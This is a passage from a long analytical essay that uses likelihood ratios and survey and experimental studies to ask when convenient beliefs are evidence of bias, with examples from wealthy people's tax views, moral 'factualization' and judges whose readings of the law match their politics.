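In the last row, people like Connor nearly always hold his opinion, biased or not, so it isn't evidence of bias and the chance that he is biased stays at 40%. A good innocent explanation cancels the evidence from convenience and leaves Connor as likely to be biased as any other billionaire.

Connor would also have trouble working out which row he belongs in. It is convenient for him to remember holding the belief before he was rich, and wishes can bias how people search their memories. Outside evidence would be better, and political scientists and economists have collected some.

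### What rich people think

A survey can show how many people hold a view, but not which of them are biased. In the example, it would find that 66 of 100 billionaires want lower taxes. If a researcher could also find 100 people who were like the billionaires in every way except that they had no money at stake, 50 of them would want lower taxes. If wishes never push anyone toward higher taxes, the gap of 16 is the number of billionaires whose wishes changed their answer. So 36 of the 66 are biased, but only 16, about a quarter of the 66, want lower taxes *because* they are biased. The other 20 biased billionaires would have wanted lower taxes anyway.

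A survey would give the same result if 32 billionaires were biased and all 32 wanted lower taxes, or if all 100 were biased and 66 wanted lower taxes. Surveys are therefore better at showing how often self-interest changes people's conclusions than how often it biases their reasoning.

*Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans* (Page, Bartels and Seawright, 2013) reports a pilot survey of roughly the richest 1% of Americans. The respondents were much more conservative than the general public on taxation, regulation and especially social welfare programs. Self-interest would produce this pattern, but it would also appear if conservative people were more likely to get rich.

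Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018), in *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, found a group of rich people who don't fit this pattern. In February 2017 they surveyed 691 founders and chief executives of technology companies, most of them millionaires, and compared those in the United States with political donors and the public. About 76% of the founders supported higher taxes on people making over $250,000 a year, 83% supported them on people making over $1 million, and 82% supported universal healthcare even if it meant raising taxes.

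One of the survey's questions, close to Connor's outlook, was whether people would like to live in a society where government provides only defense and police, "so that people could be left alone to earn whatever they could". Among the technology founders, 23.5% agreed, compared with 43.8% of ordinary Democrats and 62.5% of ordinary Republicans. If Connor made his money in technology, his view is more common among people with far less to gain from it than among his peers.

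His wealth may still have influenced him. The founders were mostly Democrats, and Broockman and his colleagues had correctly expected them to score low on racial resentment, which tends to go with opposition to redistribution. Founders with the same background but no money might have agreed with the libertarian statement even less often, in which case wealth would have raised the figure. But it is hard to believe that self-interest dominates opinions about tax when four out of five people in such a group want the government to tax people like them more heavily.

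The founders were far less supportive of regulation. About 82% thought it was too difficult to fire workers, and 74% wanted labor unions to have less influence, compared with 33% of Democrats in the public and 18% of Democratic donors. They were more conservative on regulation as a whole than ordinary Republicans. On an uncharitable reading, supporting higher taxes may be the easier concession, because a founder pays no income tax on the growth in his shares until he sells them, whereas unions and firing rules affect how he runs his company every day.

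Broockman and his colleagues tested whether self-interest explained the founders' opposition to regulation. They asked half of each sample whether Uber's surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, was fair, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among the founders, 93% thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96% thought the florists' was, though presumably few of them had a financial interest in florists. Most Democrats and Republicans in the public thought the florists' pricing was unfair. In another test, the founders became more hostile to regulation when a question mentioned the technology industry, but so did other Democrats, and Democratic donors shifted further than the founders did.

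These results are evidence against a crude kind of bias, in which people want free markets only for themselves. They are weaker evidence against the kind Kunda describes, in which people look for a case that would persuade a neutral observer. A founder who wanted Uber to be in the right would be unlikely to persuade such an observer with the principle that Uber may charge what it likes. He would do much better with the principle that any seller may, though he would then have to apply it to florists too. He could easily accept a broad principle if most of its other applications didn't affect him.

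Evidence about students is more informative, because students don't yet own companies. Broockman and his colleagues surveyed undergraduates at Stanford, which produces more founders of technology companies than any other American university. Given four combinations of views, 57% of computer science majors chose to tax the wealthy for social programs but not to regulate business tightly. So did 60% of the founders, but only 39% of biology majors. Much of the founders' outlook therefore seems to have come before their fortunes, which is the first of the innocent explanations above. The students may have been thinking of their future interests, but then they should have objected to taxes on the wealthy as well.

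Unions were an exception. The computer science majors resembled other Democrats in their views of unions, so the founders' hostility probably developed later. Owning a company gives people both a reason to dislike unions and experience of dealing with them, and the survey can't separate their effects. Broockman told the Stanford Graduate School of Business that he was sure self-interest explained at least some of the founders' political views, but he and his colleagues also say their data can't show what caused what.

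### Opinions that people share without the interest

An opinion that suits the rich is weaker evidence of bias if many people who don't gain from it also hold it. One example is opposition to the estate tax, which the US government charges on large inheritances. The Heritage Foundation (2017), a conservative think tank, cites Larry Bartels's book *Unequal Democracy* as showing that 62.9% of people with family incomes under $50,000 supported abolishing the tax completely, although they were unlikely to benefit.

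Suppose this 62.9% is the share of unbiased rich people who would want to abolish the estate tax. The likelihood ratio is then at most 1 ÷ 0.629, or about 1.6, even if every biased rich person wants to abolish it. If we start with a 40% chance that a rich person is biased, learning that they oppose the tax raises that chance to 51% at most. It rises less if fewer biased rich people oppose the tax.

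People with no stake in the tax are not always a good benchmark, though. Brian Leiter's example of the "death tax" was meant to show that people of modest means can oppose an inheritance tax because their opposition serves the rich. If campaigns by wealthy people persuaded some of the 62.9%, then fewer than 62.9% of people would oppose the tax after an unbiased look at it, and the likelihood ratio could be larger. The right figure depends on what people would think if nobody's interests had shaped the debate, and no survey can measure that.

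Across policy as a whole, rich and middle-income Americans agree more than 90% of the time, according to *When do the rich win*. If agreement means that most people in both groups take the same side, self-interest could still have an effect, since the groups would count as agreeing even if 66% of one and 51% of the other supported a policy. But the figure does suggest that rich people share most of their political opinions with people who are not rich, so convenience would seldom be a reason to single them out.

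### When luck changes people's interests

People usually choose their work and partly choose how hard they pursue money, so a survey of the rich mixes the effect of wealth with the effect of whatever made them rich. Researchers can separate the two when luck decides who gets the money or property.

Di Tella, Galiani and Schargrodsky (2004), in *Property Rights and Beliefs*, found such a case on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. In 1981 about 1,800 landless families occupied two areas of wasteland that they took to be state property, but the land had thirteen private owners. In 1984 the province passed a law expropriating the land to give it to the squatters. Eight owners accepted compensation, and the squatters on their land began to receive legal titles in 1989. The other five went to court, and four of their cases were still open two decades after the law passed. Families who had arrived at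 the same time and lived in the same neighborhood therefore ended up with or without titles depending on whether the owner of their plot, about whom they had known nothing when they chose it, accepted compensation.

In early 2003, interviewers who did not know the purpose of the research questioned people on 448 randomly chosen plots. They asked, among other things, whether a person can succeed alone or needs the support of a large group, whether money is important for happiness, and whether people who work hard end up better off. Di Tella and his colleagues combined the answers into an index of beliefs favorable to a free market. Squatters without titles scored 78% of the Buenos Aires average, and squatters with titles scored 98%. *The Formation of Beliefs*, the published version of the paper, reports that the index is 20% higher for squatters with titles than for those without.

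Luck determined which families got titles, so those families had not been keener on markets to begin with, and no trait of theirs explains both the property and the beliefs. This rules out two of the innocent explanations but leaves a third, that people learned something from owning their property. According to the World Bank's *Land titling*, the new owners invested more in their property and their children got more schooling, though incomes and access to credit did not improve. A family that has improved its house without fear of eviction may reasonably think better of individual effort than a family that could lose its home in court.

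Di Tella and his colleagues discuss two explanations. Owners may have learned from a new kind of experience, or they may have had new reasons to manage their own beliefs, for example by telling themselves that effort is rewarded so that they would keep working hard. The researchers found suggestive evidence for the second explanation. But the beliefs they measured fit an owner's interests only loosely. It is not obvious what a squatter with a land title gains by thinking that money matters for happiness. The experiment is better evidence that people's circumstances affect their outlook than that people adopt whatever conclusions benefit them.

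Lottery winners come closer to Connor's case. *Personal Income and Attitudes toward Redistribution* (Doherty, Gerber and Green, 2006) surveyed winners and compared people who had won different amounts. Larger prizes made people more hostile to the estate tax and slightly more hostile to government redistribution. They had little effect on views about economic inequality in general, or about whether the government should provide social insurance. The winners seem to have changed their minds mainly about a tax that had become a threat to them, without adopting a new political philosophy.

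This suggests that Connor's interest could easily have made him dislike income tax. It is less clear that money alone would have given him a theory on which all income tax is theft. But a prize is a single event, and Connor has had years to work out a theory, often among other people who would benefit from it.

### Whether self-interest matters to most people

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether self-interest has much effect on ordinary people's opinions. David Sears and Carolyn Funk reviewed the evidence around 1990 and concluded that it usually has little. Whether someone would gain from a policy generally predicted his opinion much less well than his party, his ideology or his attitudes toward other groups did. They found exceptions where the stakes were large and obvious, including taxes.

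Jason Weeden and Robert Kurzban disagree, arguing in their 2014 book *The Hidden Agenda of the Political Mind* and in later work that self-interest is often a major influence on opinion. They say earlier researchers missed it partly because of the methods they used. Some earlier studies counted only short-term financial gain as an interest. Many also compared people of the same party and ideology to see whether interest made a further difference.

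The dispute over these comparisons is hard to resolve. Suppose that rich people tend to become Republicans because Republicans promise lower taxes, and then oppose taxes because they are Republicans. If a researcher compares rich Republicans only with poor Republicans, the two groups will have similar opinions, and wealth will seem to have had no effect even though it worked through the choice of party. If the researcher ignores party, differences that come from religion, region or parents will also be counted as effects of self-interest. Either choice could be wrong for a particular group, and only designs like the ones with squatters and lottery winners avoid it.

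Both camps give some reason to suspect Connor's view. Weeden and Kurzban would expect interest to have shaped it. Sears and Funk would not expect this of most people on most questions, but Connor's stake in income tax is unusually large and obvious. If a retired teacher whose tax bill would change by a few dollars held the same opinion, Sears and Funk would have little reason to attribute it to her interests.

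### Denied trade-offs

Beliefs can be convenient for reasons other than money. In May 2015 Nebraska's legislature abolished the death penalty over Governor Pete Ricketts's veto. A supporter of the ban said that the death penalty was not pro-life and did not deter crime. Ricketts was confident that the death penalty was consistent with both Catholic teaching and public safety. Liu, Wojcik and Ditto, in *Moral Coherence Processes and Denial of Moral Complexity*, were struck that neither side conceded doing the right thing might have drawbacks.

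Levy argues that this is typical of disputed moral questions. Each side thinks that acting on its own view would have much better consequences than acting on its opponents' view. He means consequences that both sides care about, such as fewer murders and fewer wrongful executions, so they disagree about more than values. Yet people think this even when they did not reach their moral view by weighing consequences. Levy concludes that they see the consequences as they want to see them.

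A man who opposes the death penalty because he thinks the state should never kill a prisoner doesn't need to believe that it fails to deter murder, since his principle has no bearing on whether it does. We would expect a fair number of people like him to say that the state should abolish executions even though they save some lives. When almost nobody says this, it looks as though their moral view has influenced their factual one.

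Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, measured how rare such people are. They asked over 1,500 people about capital punishment, embryonic stem cell research, harsh interrogation and condom education in high schools. For each issue, they asked first how right or wrong the practice was regardless of its consequences (for example, whether the death penalty is wrong even if it prevents violent crime), and then about its costs and benefits. On all four issues, the more immoral people thought a practice was in itself, the fewer benefits and the more costs they expected from it. Few people saw a dilemma. The pattern also appeared for global warming, vegetarianism, casual sex and other subjects.

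This pattern even appeared in an invented case that nobody has a stake in. A runaway trolley is about to kill several people, and the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a footbridge into its path. Participants who thought pushing him was wrong also thought his body was less likely to stop the trolley and that he would suffer more pain.

Such results might have an innocent explanation. People may think the death penalty is wrong because they believe it doesn't work. It is sensible to base moral views on factual beliefs in this way, and they may have ignored the words "even if". To test this explanation, Liu and Ditto asked participants for their opinions on capital punishment before and after reading an essay arguing that it was either inherently moral or inherently immoral. The essays made purely moral arguments and did not mention deterrence, wrongful convictions or any other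 consequence. They shifted people's factual beliefs as well as their moral views. People who had come to see the death penalty as more immoral now thought it less likely to prevent crime and more likely to kill the innocent.

This is good evidence that moral views can influence factual ones in the direction Levy describes, but it doesn't quite prove that the influence is irrational. A reader who finds one side's moral case better than he expected may reasonably trust that side more in general, including what he remembers of its claims about crime. Some participants may also have tried to sound consistent. Greater trust would not explain the footbridge case, where no side has made any claims for people to trust. But nobody changed people's moral views at random in that case, so it can't show which belief came first.

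In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto use "factualization" to mean constructing factual-looking justifications for moral opinions. They think it partly explains why American conservatives and liberals disagree about facts as well as values.

The philosopher Roger White doubts that patterns like this should worry anyone more than plain disagreement does. He imagines one controversy in which people's opinions are scattered at random and another in which they follow people's backgrounds or interests. White thinks the second gives us no stronger reason to lose confidence than the first. Worsnip replies that the correlation makes motivated reasoning more likely on both sides. The odds calculation partly supports Worsnip. If beliefs about deterrence were unrelated to moral views about execution, holding the belief that suits one's morals would have a likelihood ratio of 1. A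 correlation can push the ratio above 1, but only if no innocent explanation accounts for it.

Bernie, who thinks that tariffs help both American workers and the foreign poor, is the clearest example of a denied trade-off among Worsnip's characters. Worsnip connects him with a tendency that Robert Jervis, a scholar of international politics, described in 1976 as "belief overkill". People prone to it come to see every consideration as favoring the same side of an issue, so that they never have to give up one good thing for another.

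Some policies do have everything in their favor, and Bernie may have a theory that implies tariffs are one of them. He could think, for instance, that free trade drives down wages everywhere by letting companies play workers in different countries off against each other. Then both of his beliefs would come from the same theory, and it would be no great coincidence that they agree.

Even unbiased campaigners are also more likely than other people to see no trade-off. Imagine 50 people with no stake in trade who all think that tariffs help American workers. Half of them think that tariffs help the foreign poor too, and half think that tariffs hurt them. Those who see only benefits have more reason to campaign, so suppose that all 25 of them do, but only 5 of the 25 who see a serious cost. Then 25 of the 30 campaigners, or 83%, will deny that there is a trade-off. If 90% of biased campaigners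 deny it, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.08, and Bernie's denial raises the chance that he is biased from 40% to 42%.

That defense works only if Bernie's opinion about the foreign poor helped bring him into the campaign. If he joined because of his union friends and formed his opinion about poor countries later, he was already committed when he looked at the evidence, and the likelihood ratio is much higher. Either way, Levy's conclusion is about the factual belief, so Bernie can still think he owes a great deal to American workers while becoming less sure that what he does for them harms no one else.

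## Judges whose readings of the law match their politics

Connor has one suspicious opinion about tax, and plenty of people with no money at stake share it. Amy, the conservative originalist on the Supreme Court, has a long series of readings that suit her politics. Any one of them could easily be right, but Worsnip argues that a coincidence between the law and her politics becomes harder to believe with each additional reading.

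### Ten rulings

Suppose Amy has interpreted ten politically charged statutes, and nine of her readings match her politics. An unbiased judge's readings would match Amy's politics half the time, and a biased judge's would match 90% of the time. (Even a biased judge sometimes meets a text that leaves her no room.) Each match then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, the same modest figure as for Connor's one belief. The mismatch has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.5, or 0.2, and counts in Amy's favor. If the rulings are independent of each other, the ratios multiply:

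1.8⁹ × 0.2 ≈ 40

Amy's record is about 40 times as likely if she is biased as if she is not. Someone who initially thought there was a 10% chance she was biased should now think the chance is about 82%.

Now suppose that an unbiased judge with Amy's training and method would match her politics 80% of the time. Each match then has a ratio of only 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125, and the mismatch has a ratio of 0.1 ÷ 0.2, or 0.5. Multiplying the ratios for all her cases gives about 1.4, which raises a 10% chance of bias to only 14%. The table shows the figures in between.

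| How often an unbiased judge would match Amy's politics | Likelihood ratio for nine matches in ten | Chance of bias, starting from 10% | Chance of bias, starting from 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 82% | 96% |
| 60% | 9.6 | 52% | 87% |
| 70% | 3.2 | 26% | 68% |
| 80% | 1.4 | 14% | 49% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 10% | 40% |

Amy's ten rulings are the same in every row. Two people can agree about all ten and still disagree about whether she is biased, because they differ on how often an honest judge like her would have reached the same results.

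The calculation also assumes that the rulings are independent, and they may not be. Suppose honest judges choose a method of interpretation without thinking about politics, and that method then settles every case. Half of them choose a method that matches their politics 90% of the time, and the other half choose one that matches 10% of the time. Half of the honest judges will then be as likely as a biased judge to have a record like Amy's. The likelihood ratio falls from 40 to 2, so ten rulings are barely better evidence of bias than one belief.

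Worsnip adds that the coincidence is greater still when several justices with opposing politics each keep finding that the law matches their politics. He thinks this makes motivated reasoning likely on both sides, and that an individual justice needs a special reason to think herself immune. But presidents choose justices partly for how they expect them to rule. If conservative presidents look for lawyers whose honest methods give conservative results, and liberal presidents look for the opposite, the Court will divide this way even if no justice reasons badly. The division makes bias more likely only to the extent that appointments don't explain it.

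### Why an honest judge's record might match

People rarely go to court when they know they will lose, so judges mostly decide disputes whose outcome was uncertain. Legal scholars call this the Priest–Klein effect, after the two who described it in 1984. Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, imagine that 99.99% of potential disputes never reach a judge because everyone can see how any judge would rule. Even if politics decided all the others, it would decide only one potential dispute in 10,000. The Supreme Court's cases are harder still, since the justices mostly choose questions on which lower courts have disagreed.

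This is a good reason not to conclude from the Court's divisions that law in general is politics, but it helps Amy much less. Hard cases explain why judges disagree, but not why the disagreement follows their politics. If the arguments are evenly balanced, a judge whose politics play no part should reach the conservative result about half the time, as in the first row of the table. Hard cases also leave more uncertainty, and so more room for wishes to influence the judgment. The selection of cases can even hide bias, because people who know that a court's judges share a leaning may not bring the cases that would reveal it.

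The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin offered a better explanation of the match. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he argued that judges should look for the principles that both fit past legal decisions and show them in their best moral light. When two readings fit the record about equally well, the one with the stronger moral justification is better. What the law is therefore depends partly on what is morally right, and honest judges with different moral views will reach different conclusions. Miles and Sunstein (2008), in *The New Legal Realism*, raise this as a possible explanation for the differences between judges chosen by Democratic and Republican presidents.

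Some laws are so broad that judges have to decide what they are meant to achieve. One is the Sherman Act, an antitrust law that forbids any "restraint of trade". Justice William Douglas thought it should keep economic power dispersed, while Robert Bork, a law professor and later a judge, thought it should protect consumer welfare. Each view suited its holder's politics, but Kahan and colleagues argue that no lawyer would accuse either man of substituting politics for law. They distinguish values internal to the law, which judges have to use, from commitments external to it, such as wanting to help a candidate win an election. Researchers who code rulings as liberal or conservative count both as "ideology".

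If Dworkin is right, 80% may be a reasonable figure for an honest judge. But Amy can't use this defense, because she thinks judges should set their moral and political views aside. What the public understood by a word in 1964 doesn't depend on whether abortion is wrong or unions are good for workers, so on her theory there is no reason for her moral views to predict her readings. She could adopt Dworkin's theory and keep all her rulings, but she would then have to give up the belief we are asking about, that the original meaning requires those rulings.

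A philosopher's post on a Cardiff University blog, *Samuel Alito and the Ethics of Suspicion* (2025), makes this argument about a sitting justice. The philosopher finds the match between Alito's readings and his conservative convictions especially striking because Alito professes originalism, whereas some liberal justices have openly said that a judge's values have a role. The post reports that Alito has only once been the sole conservative to join the liberal justices. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because even an honest justice at one end of the bench will seldom be the only one to join the other side. An argument strong enough to persuade him will usually have persuaded a more moderate colleague too.

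Amy could also argue that originalism itself favors conservative results. People in earlier centuries had more conservative attitudes about many things, so a judge who reads old laws as their contemporaries did may often reach rulings that conservatives like. She could apply the method without error and still rule in line with her politics in nine cases out of ten.

This moves the suspicion from her rulings to her choice of method. Speakers on the legal podcast *Dissenting Opinions* note that originalism has not always been conservative. In the 1940s Justices Hugo Black and Felix Frankfurter disagreed about whether the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted after the Civil War, made the Bill of Rights binding on the states. Black's position was both more originalist and more liberal. Adam Chilton, a law professor, suggests on the podcast that conservatives later wanted a theory to explain what they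 thought was wrong with the Supreme Court's decisions. If Amy took up originalism because she liked its results, the motivated step came before she read any statutes. Checking her opinions one at a time would not reveal the bias, and her nine matches would all follow from one convenient belief.

A person can arrive at both conservatism and originalism innocently. If she distrusts rapid change and powerful officials, she might honestly favor both low taxes and judges who keep to the text. But then she has to defend her choice of originalism against people who weigh these concerns differently, and she can't cite the method's neutrality as evidence that she chose it neutrally.

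### How judges vote

Jeffrey Segal and Harold Spaeth defend the attitudinal model, which holds that Supreme Court justices decide cases by comparing the facts with their own political attitudes. The rival legal model holds that texts and precedents determine their decisions. Justices are freer than other judges to vote as they like because they hold office for life and no higher court can overrule them. According to Miles and Sunstein, political scientists who test the two models against each other often reject the legal one.

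A fair test has to measure justices' attitudes without looking at their votes, or it will be circular. In 1989 Segal and Albert Cover scored justices on how newspaper editorials described them between nomination and confirmation. These scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with the share of liberal votes the justices later cast in civil liberties cases. This is strong evidence that politics and rulings go together, but the votes of a Dworkinian judge, or of one whose interpretive method tended to produce results that fit their politics, would be just as easy to predict.

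*The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2025) examines about 640,000 decisions made from 1985 to 2020 by the federal appeals courts, one level below the Supreme Court. These courts usually sit in panels of three judges. Cohen found that a panel's mix of Democratic and Republican appointees was associated with the outcome in types of cases that make up about 90% of the total. Earlier researchers had mostly looked at a few subjects, including controversial ones such as abortion, affirmative action and capital punishment (listed in the VoxEU article of the same title). Circuit courts largely assign judges to panels by lot, so panels of different composition get a similar mix of easy and hard cases, and the difficulty of the cases can't explain why their decisions differ.

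Democratic appointees tended to favor the weaker side when one side seemed weaker, and were more willing to reverse the lower court when neither did. These tendencies don't look much like motivated reasoning in Kunda's sense, because hardly anyone has strong wishes about how often appeals courts should reverse trial judges in disputes between two similar companies. It seems more likely that the two groups of judges have different general outlooks, on helping weak parties or on deferring to the judge who heard the evidence, and apply them everywhere. An effect that covers 90% of cases is better evidence that judges' outlooks matter than that judges reason toward results they want.

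Cohen and the economist Rajeev Dehejia then asked whether appeals judges treat trial judges from the other party differently. India Education Diary's *NYU Study Uncovers Rising Partisanship in Federal Circuit Courts of Appeals* gives the main results of their working paper. Panels of Democratic judges were 6.9 percentage points more likely to reverse Republican trial judges than Democratic ones. Republican panels were 3.6 points less likely to reverse fellow Republicans. A trial judge's party is not a legal reason to reverse a ruling, so this is closer to a sign of bias. But Republican trial judges may make more of the rulings that Democratic appeals judges think are mistaken, so the panels could be responding to the rulings rather than to who made them.

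Free speech cases are a better test, because nearly all lawyers agree that the First Amendment protects speakers whatever their politics. Lee Epstein, Christopher Parker and Segal studied more than 4,500 of the justices' votes in such cases between the 1953 and 2010 terms. Liberal justices supported free speech claims more often overall, but justices on both sides tended to favor speakers whose politics they shared. Antonin Scalia, the most famous originalist of his time, voted for conservative speakers about 65% of the time and for liberal speakers about 21%.

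Dworkin's theory doesn't excuse favoring speakers who share a judge's politics, since a speaker's politics aren't part of the law on any account. Scalia would have needed a different defense, perhaps that the liberal speakers tended to have weaker cases. That is possible, because a protester who blocks a clinic, a student with a rude banner and a company that pays for a political advertisement raise different legal questions, and the two sides may not bring these kinds of case in equal numbers. But liberal justices leaned the other way on the same cases, so at least one side was judging their strength wrongly or by a standard that happened to suit it.

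The justices also agree more often than the Court's reputation suggests. In the term that ended in July 2024, they were unanimous in a little under half of roughly sixty argued cases, and in about eleven they split with all six Republican appointees against all three Democratic appointees. A reading that Amy shares with her liberal colleagues is poor evidence that she is biased, even if it suits her. So a critic who compiles her record should check how many of her nine matches were in unanimous cases. He should also decide which outcome counts as conservative before he knows how she voted, because it is easy to find a political motive for a ruling afterward.

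### Rulings against type

Amy's one mismatch was stronger evidence than any single match. With the figures in the first row of the table, it favored the hypothesis that she is honest by 5 to 1, enough to cancel almost three matches. People who defend judges against charges of bias therefore often point to rulings that the judge can't have wanted.

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) is the usual example. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate "because of" an employee's sex, and the question was whether this protects gay and transgender workers. Neil Gorsuch, a Trump appointee, wrote for a six-justice majority that it does. He reasoned that if an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman attracted to men, the employee's sex made the difference. Few people in 1964 would have expected this result, but Gorsuch thought the words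 of the law mattered more than those expectations.

Scalia gave another example in 1989, when he voted to protect protesters who burned the American flag. He often said afterward that if it were up to him he would put such people in jail. His vote is useful evidence because he said which result he preferred, whereas we have to guess what Gorsuch wanted in *Bostock*. Gorsuch's wider politics are conservative, but he may have had no objection to protecting gay workers, in which case we learn little from the ruling about how he handles a conflict between the text and his wishes.

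A cynic can explain away any ruling that goes against a judge's politics by saying that judges care about their reputations and that an occasional surprise makes the rest of the record look principled. This could be true of a particular judge, but a cynic who thinks biased judges do this deliberately has to expect fewer matches from them, which makes the matches weaker evidence of bias. If biased judges matched their politics only 70% of the time, nine matches in ten rulings would be about 12 times as probable for a biased judge as for an honest one who matched half the time, down from the original figure of 40.

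*Bostock* also gives reason to doubt that the method constrains judges. Alito, in dissent, claimed that he too was following what the words meant in 1964. He said that ordinary people then would never have understood discrimination because of sex to include discrimination because of sexual orientation. Two conservative justices who both gave priority to the text interpreted the same phrase in opposite ways, so the text left at least one of them some freedom.

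### Experiments with judges and students

Voting records can't show how a judge would have ruled if the same law had served different politics. Joshua Furgeson, Linda Babcock and Peter Shane tested this in 2008 with law students, who had an incentive to choose the ruling that the evidence best supported. The students judged whether a hypothetical tax law was constitutional. The researchers kept the legal evidence identical but varied whether the law would raise or cut taxes. Liberals were more likely to strike the law down if it cut taxes, and conservatives were more likely to strike it down if it raised them. The change in policy affected the rulings even of students who believed their policy preferences had played no part.

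This resembles Amy's situation fairly closely. The students were interpreting legal materials and had a political stake in the answer, and the confidence some of them had in their own neutrality was no sign that they were neutral. In a second paper that year, the same researchers found that political outlook also correlates with people's preferences among methods of interpreting the Constitution, which fits the suspicion that Amy's originalism is the convenient belief. But students are not judges, and learning to disregard who benefits is a large part of a legal education. Experience on the bench might strengthen the habit.

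Kahan and colleagues gave 253 state judges, along with lawyers, law students and 800 members of the public, two ambiguous laws to interpret. One forbade people to leave "junk" or "debris" in a wildlife preserve. The defendants had left 400 large reusable water containers in a stretch of desert along the Mexican border. Half the participants read that the defendants were aid workers leaving the water for people entering the country illegally. The others read that the defendants were building a border fence and meant to drink the water themselves.

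In the other problem, a police officer had leaked confidential information to a family planning center, and the question was whether he could be guilty if he did not know the leak was illegal. The center either offered abortion services or counseled women against abortion. These details about who was involved had no bearing on what the laws meant.

In the water case, 77% of members of the public with a hierarchical and individualist outlook, roughly the political right, found that the aid workers had broken the law, but only 41% found that the fence builders had. Among those with the opposite outlook, 52% found against the aid workers and 74% against the fence builders. Averaging the two problems, Kahan and his colleagues estimated that members of the public were 22 percentage points more likely to find a violation when that verdict suited their outlook. For judges the estimate was −5 points,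 with a margin of error of 12, so if anything they leaned slightly against the verdict that suited them. The lawyers showed no clear effect either, and the law students fell between the lawyers and the public.

When asked about the dangers of climate change and of legal marijuana, the judges divided by outlook in much the same way as everyone else. Kahan and his colleagues conclude that legal training gives people what the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn called "situation sense", an eye for the features of a case that matter, and that this keeps their outlook from swaying them only when they are doing legal work.

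This is the best evidence in Amy's favor, but it is far from enough to clear her. The results were 20 times as probable if the judges had no bias as if they had a 10-point bias, but only about 3 times as probable as if they had a 5-point bias. Most judges also agreed on the problems, despite the ambiguous wording, whereas the Supreme Court specializes in questions on which judges disagree. And the experimenters varied the identity of the people in the case, but judges spend their careers learning to ignore whether they like the parties. Amy's temptation is to care about how her interpretation of a law will affect the country, which is closer to what Furgeson and his colleagues varied.

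An older experiment that Kahan and colleagues describe suggests the distinction matters. In 1999 Richard Redding and Dickon Reppucci gave judges and law students social science research on whether the death penalty deters crime. The judges' politics affected whether they would let the research settle whether the death penalty was constitutional, but not whether they would admit it as evidence in court. Kahan and colleagues reply that the constitutional question involves moral judgments internal to the law, so a political difference over it need not be bias. That reply is fair to most judges, but an originalist like Amy can't accept it.

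*Judicial Politics and Decisionmaking* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2017) reports the largest set of experiments, 25 in all, in which over 2,200 judges were given hypothetical bankruptcy, criminal and civil cases. The judges' political ideology made either no difference or a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. If judges' leanings follow a bell curve, the larger figure means that a typical judge would reach the result that suited her politics about 55% of the time in an evenly balanced case. A judge with that lean would have about a 2% chance of matching her politics in at least nine of ten such cases, so the effect found in these experiments doesn't explain a record like Amy's. She may be much more biased than the typical judge, or her method or the way presidents choose justices may account for her record.

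There is evidence that judges don't simply follow the law. In Spamann and Klöhn's (2016) *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, 32 US federal judges each spent 55 minutes on an appeal from a real case at an international war crimes tribunal. The briefs focused on one issue of law. The experimenters varied whether a weak precedent favored the defendant and which of two defendants the case involved, one of whom had a more sympathetic but legally irrelevant history. Law professors predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect, while the rates at which judges upheld the verdict differed by 45% between the two defendants.

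Similar experiments since then have had mixed results. Spamann and colleagues (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges in seven countries and again found no effect of precedent. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, asked 61 federal judges to decide a car accident case. They found no effect of sympathy and at best weak evidence that the law mattered. The earlier 45% difference came from only about sixteen judges per defendant, so the true difference could be much smaller.

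Sympathy for a defendant also differs from politics. *Heart Versus Head* (2015), by the team that ran the 25 experiments, reported that judges treated sympathetic people more favorably. For example, they were more willing to cancel a student's debt if she had borrowed to visit her sick mother than if she had borrowed for a spring break trip. Liberal and conservative judges reacted alike. Kahan and colleagues add that the student's reason for borrowing was relevant to whether she had intended to defraud her lender, so the judges may just have been applying the law.

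The findings about students also may not apply to judges. Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, gave the same case to 31 federal judges and 91 students at elite law schools. The judges' decisions were strongly associated with sympathy and not with the law, while the reverse was true of the students. Kahan and his colleagues, by contrast, had found judges less biased than students. Until someone repeats Furgeson's experiment with judges, we can't say whether judges would do better or worse than his students.

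### How a judge decides and how she justifies it

One can accept all this evidence and still say that it doesn't matter how a judge reached her conclusion, as long as she can justify it. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge in Texas, described in 1929 how he decided difficult cases. He studied the material, brooded over it and waited for a "hunch", a sudden sense of the right answer. He looked for legal reasons to support it only afterward.

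In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom argued that accounts like this describe how judges discover their decisions, which is a separate matter from how they justify them. A chemist may get an idea from a dream, and other chemists will judge it by the experiments that follow. A judge's published opinion works in the same way. Other lawyers can check whether the precedents support her claims and whether the argument is valid, and they don't need to know about her hunch or her politics to do so. (Some philosophers hold more generally that a belief's origins are irrelevant to whether it is justified.)

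Hunches can be good evidence, too. Strong chess players often recognize a good move before they have worked out why it is good, and Kahan and his colleagues think experienced judges recognize types of cases in a similar way. But a chess player who trusts a bad hunch loses the game and can learn from it, whereas a justice who misreads a statute may never find out. No later result shows whether she was right, and her critics would say she was wrong even if she had read the statute correctly.

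The defense works best where the published reasons leave only one possible answer, and often they don't. An essay by the Prindle Institute (2024), an ethics center, considers provisions that had several meanings for the people who enacted them, perhaps because the drafters left them vague so that groups who disagreed could all vote for them. An originalist has to choose one of those meanings, and originalism gives no basis for the choice. Her published justification leaves out whatever makes her prefer one, because her theory has no place for it.

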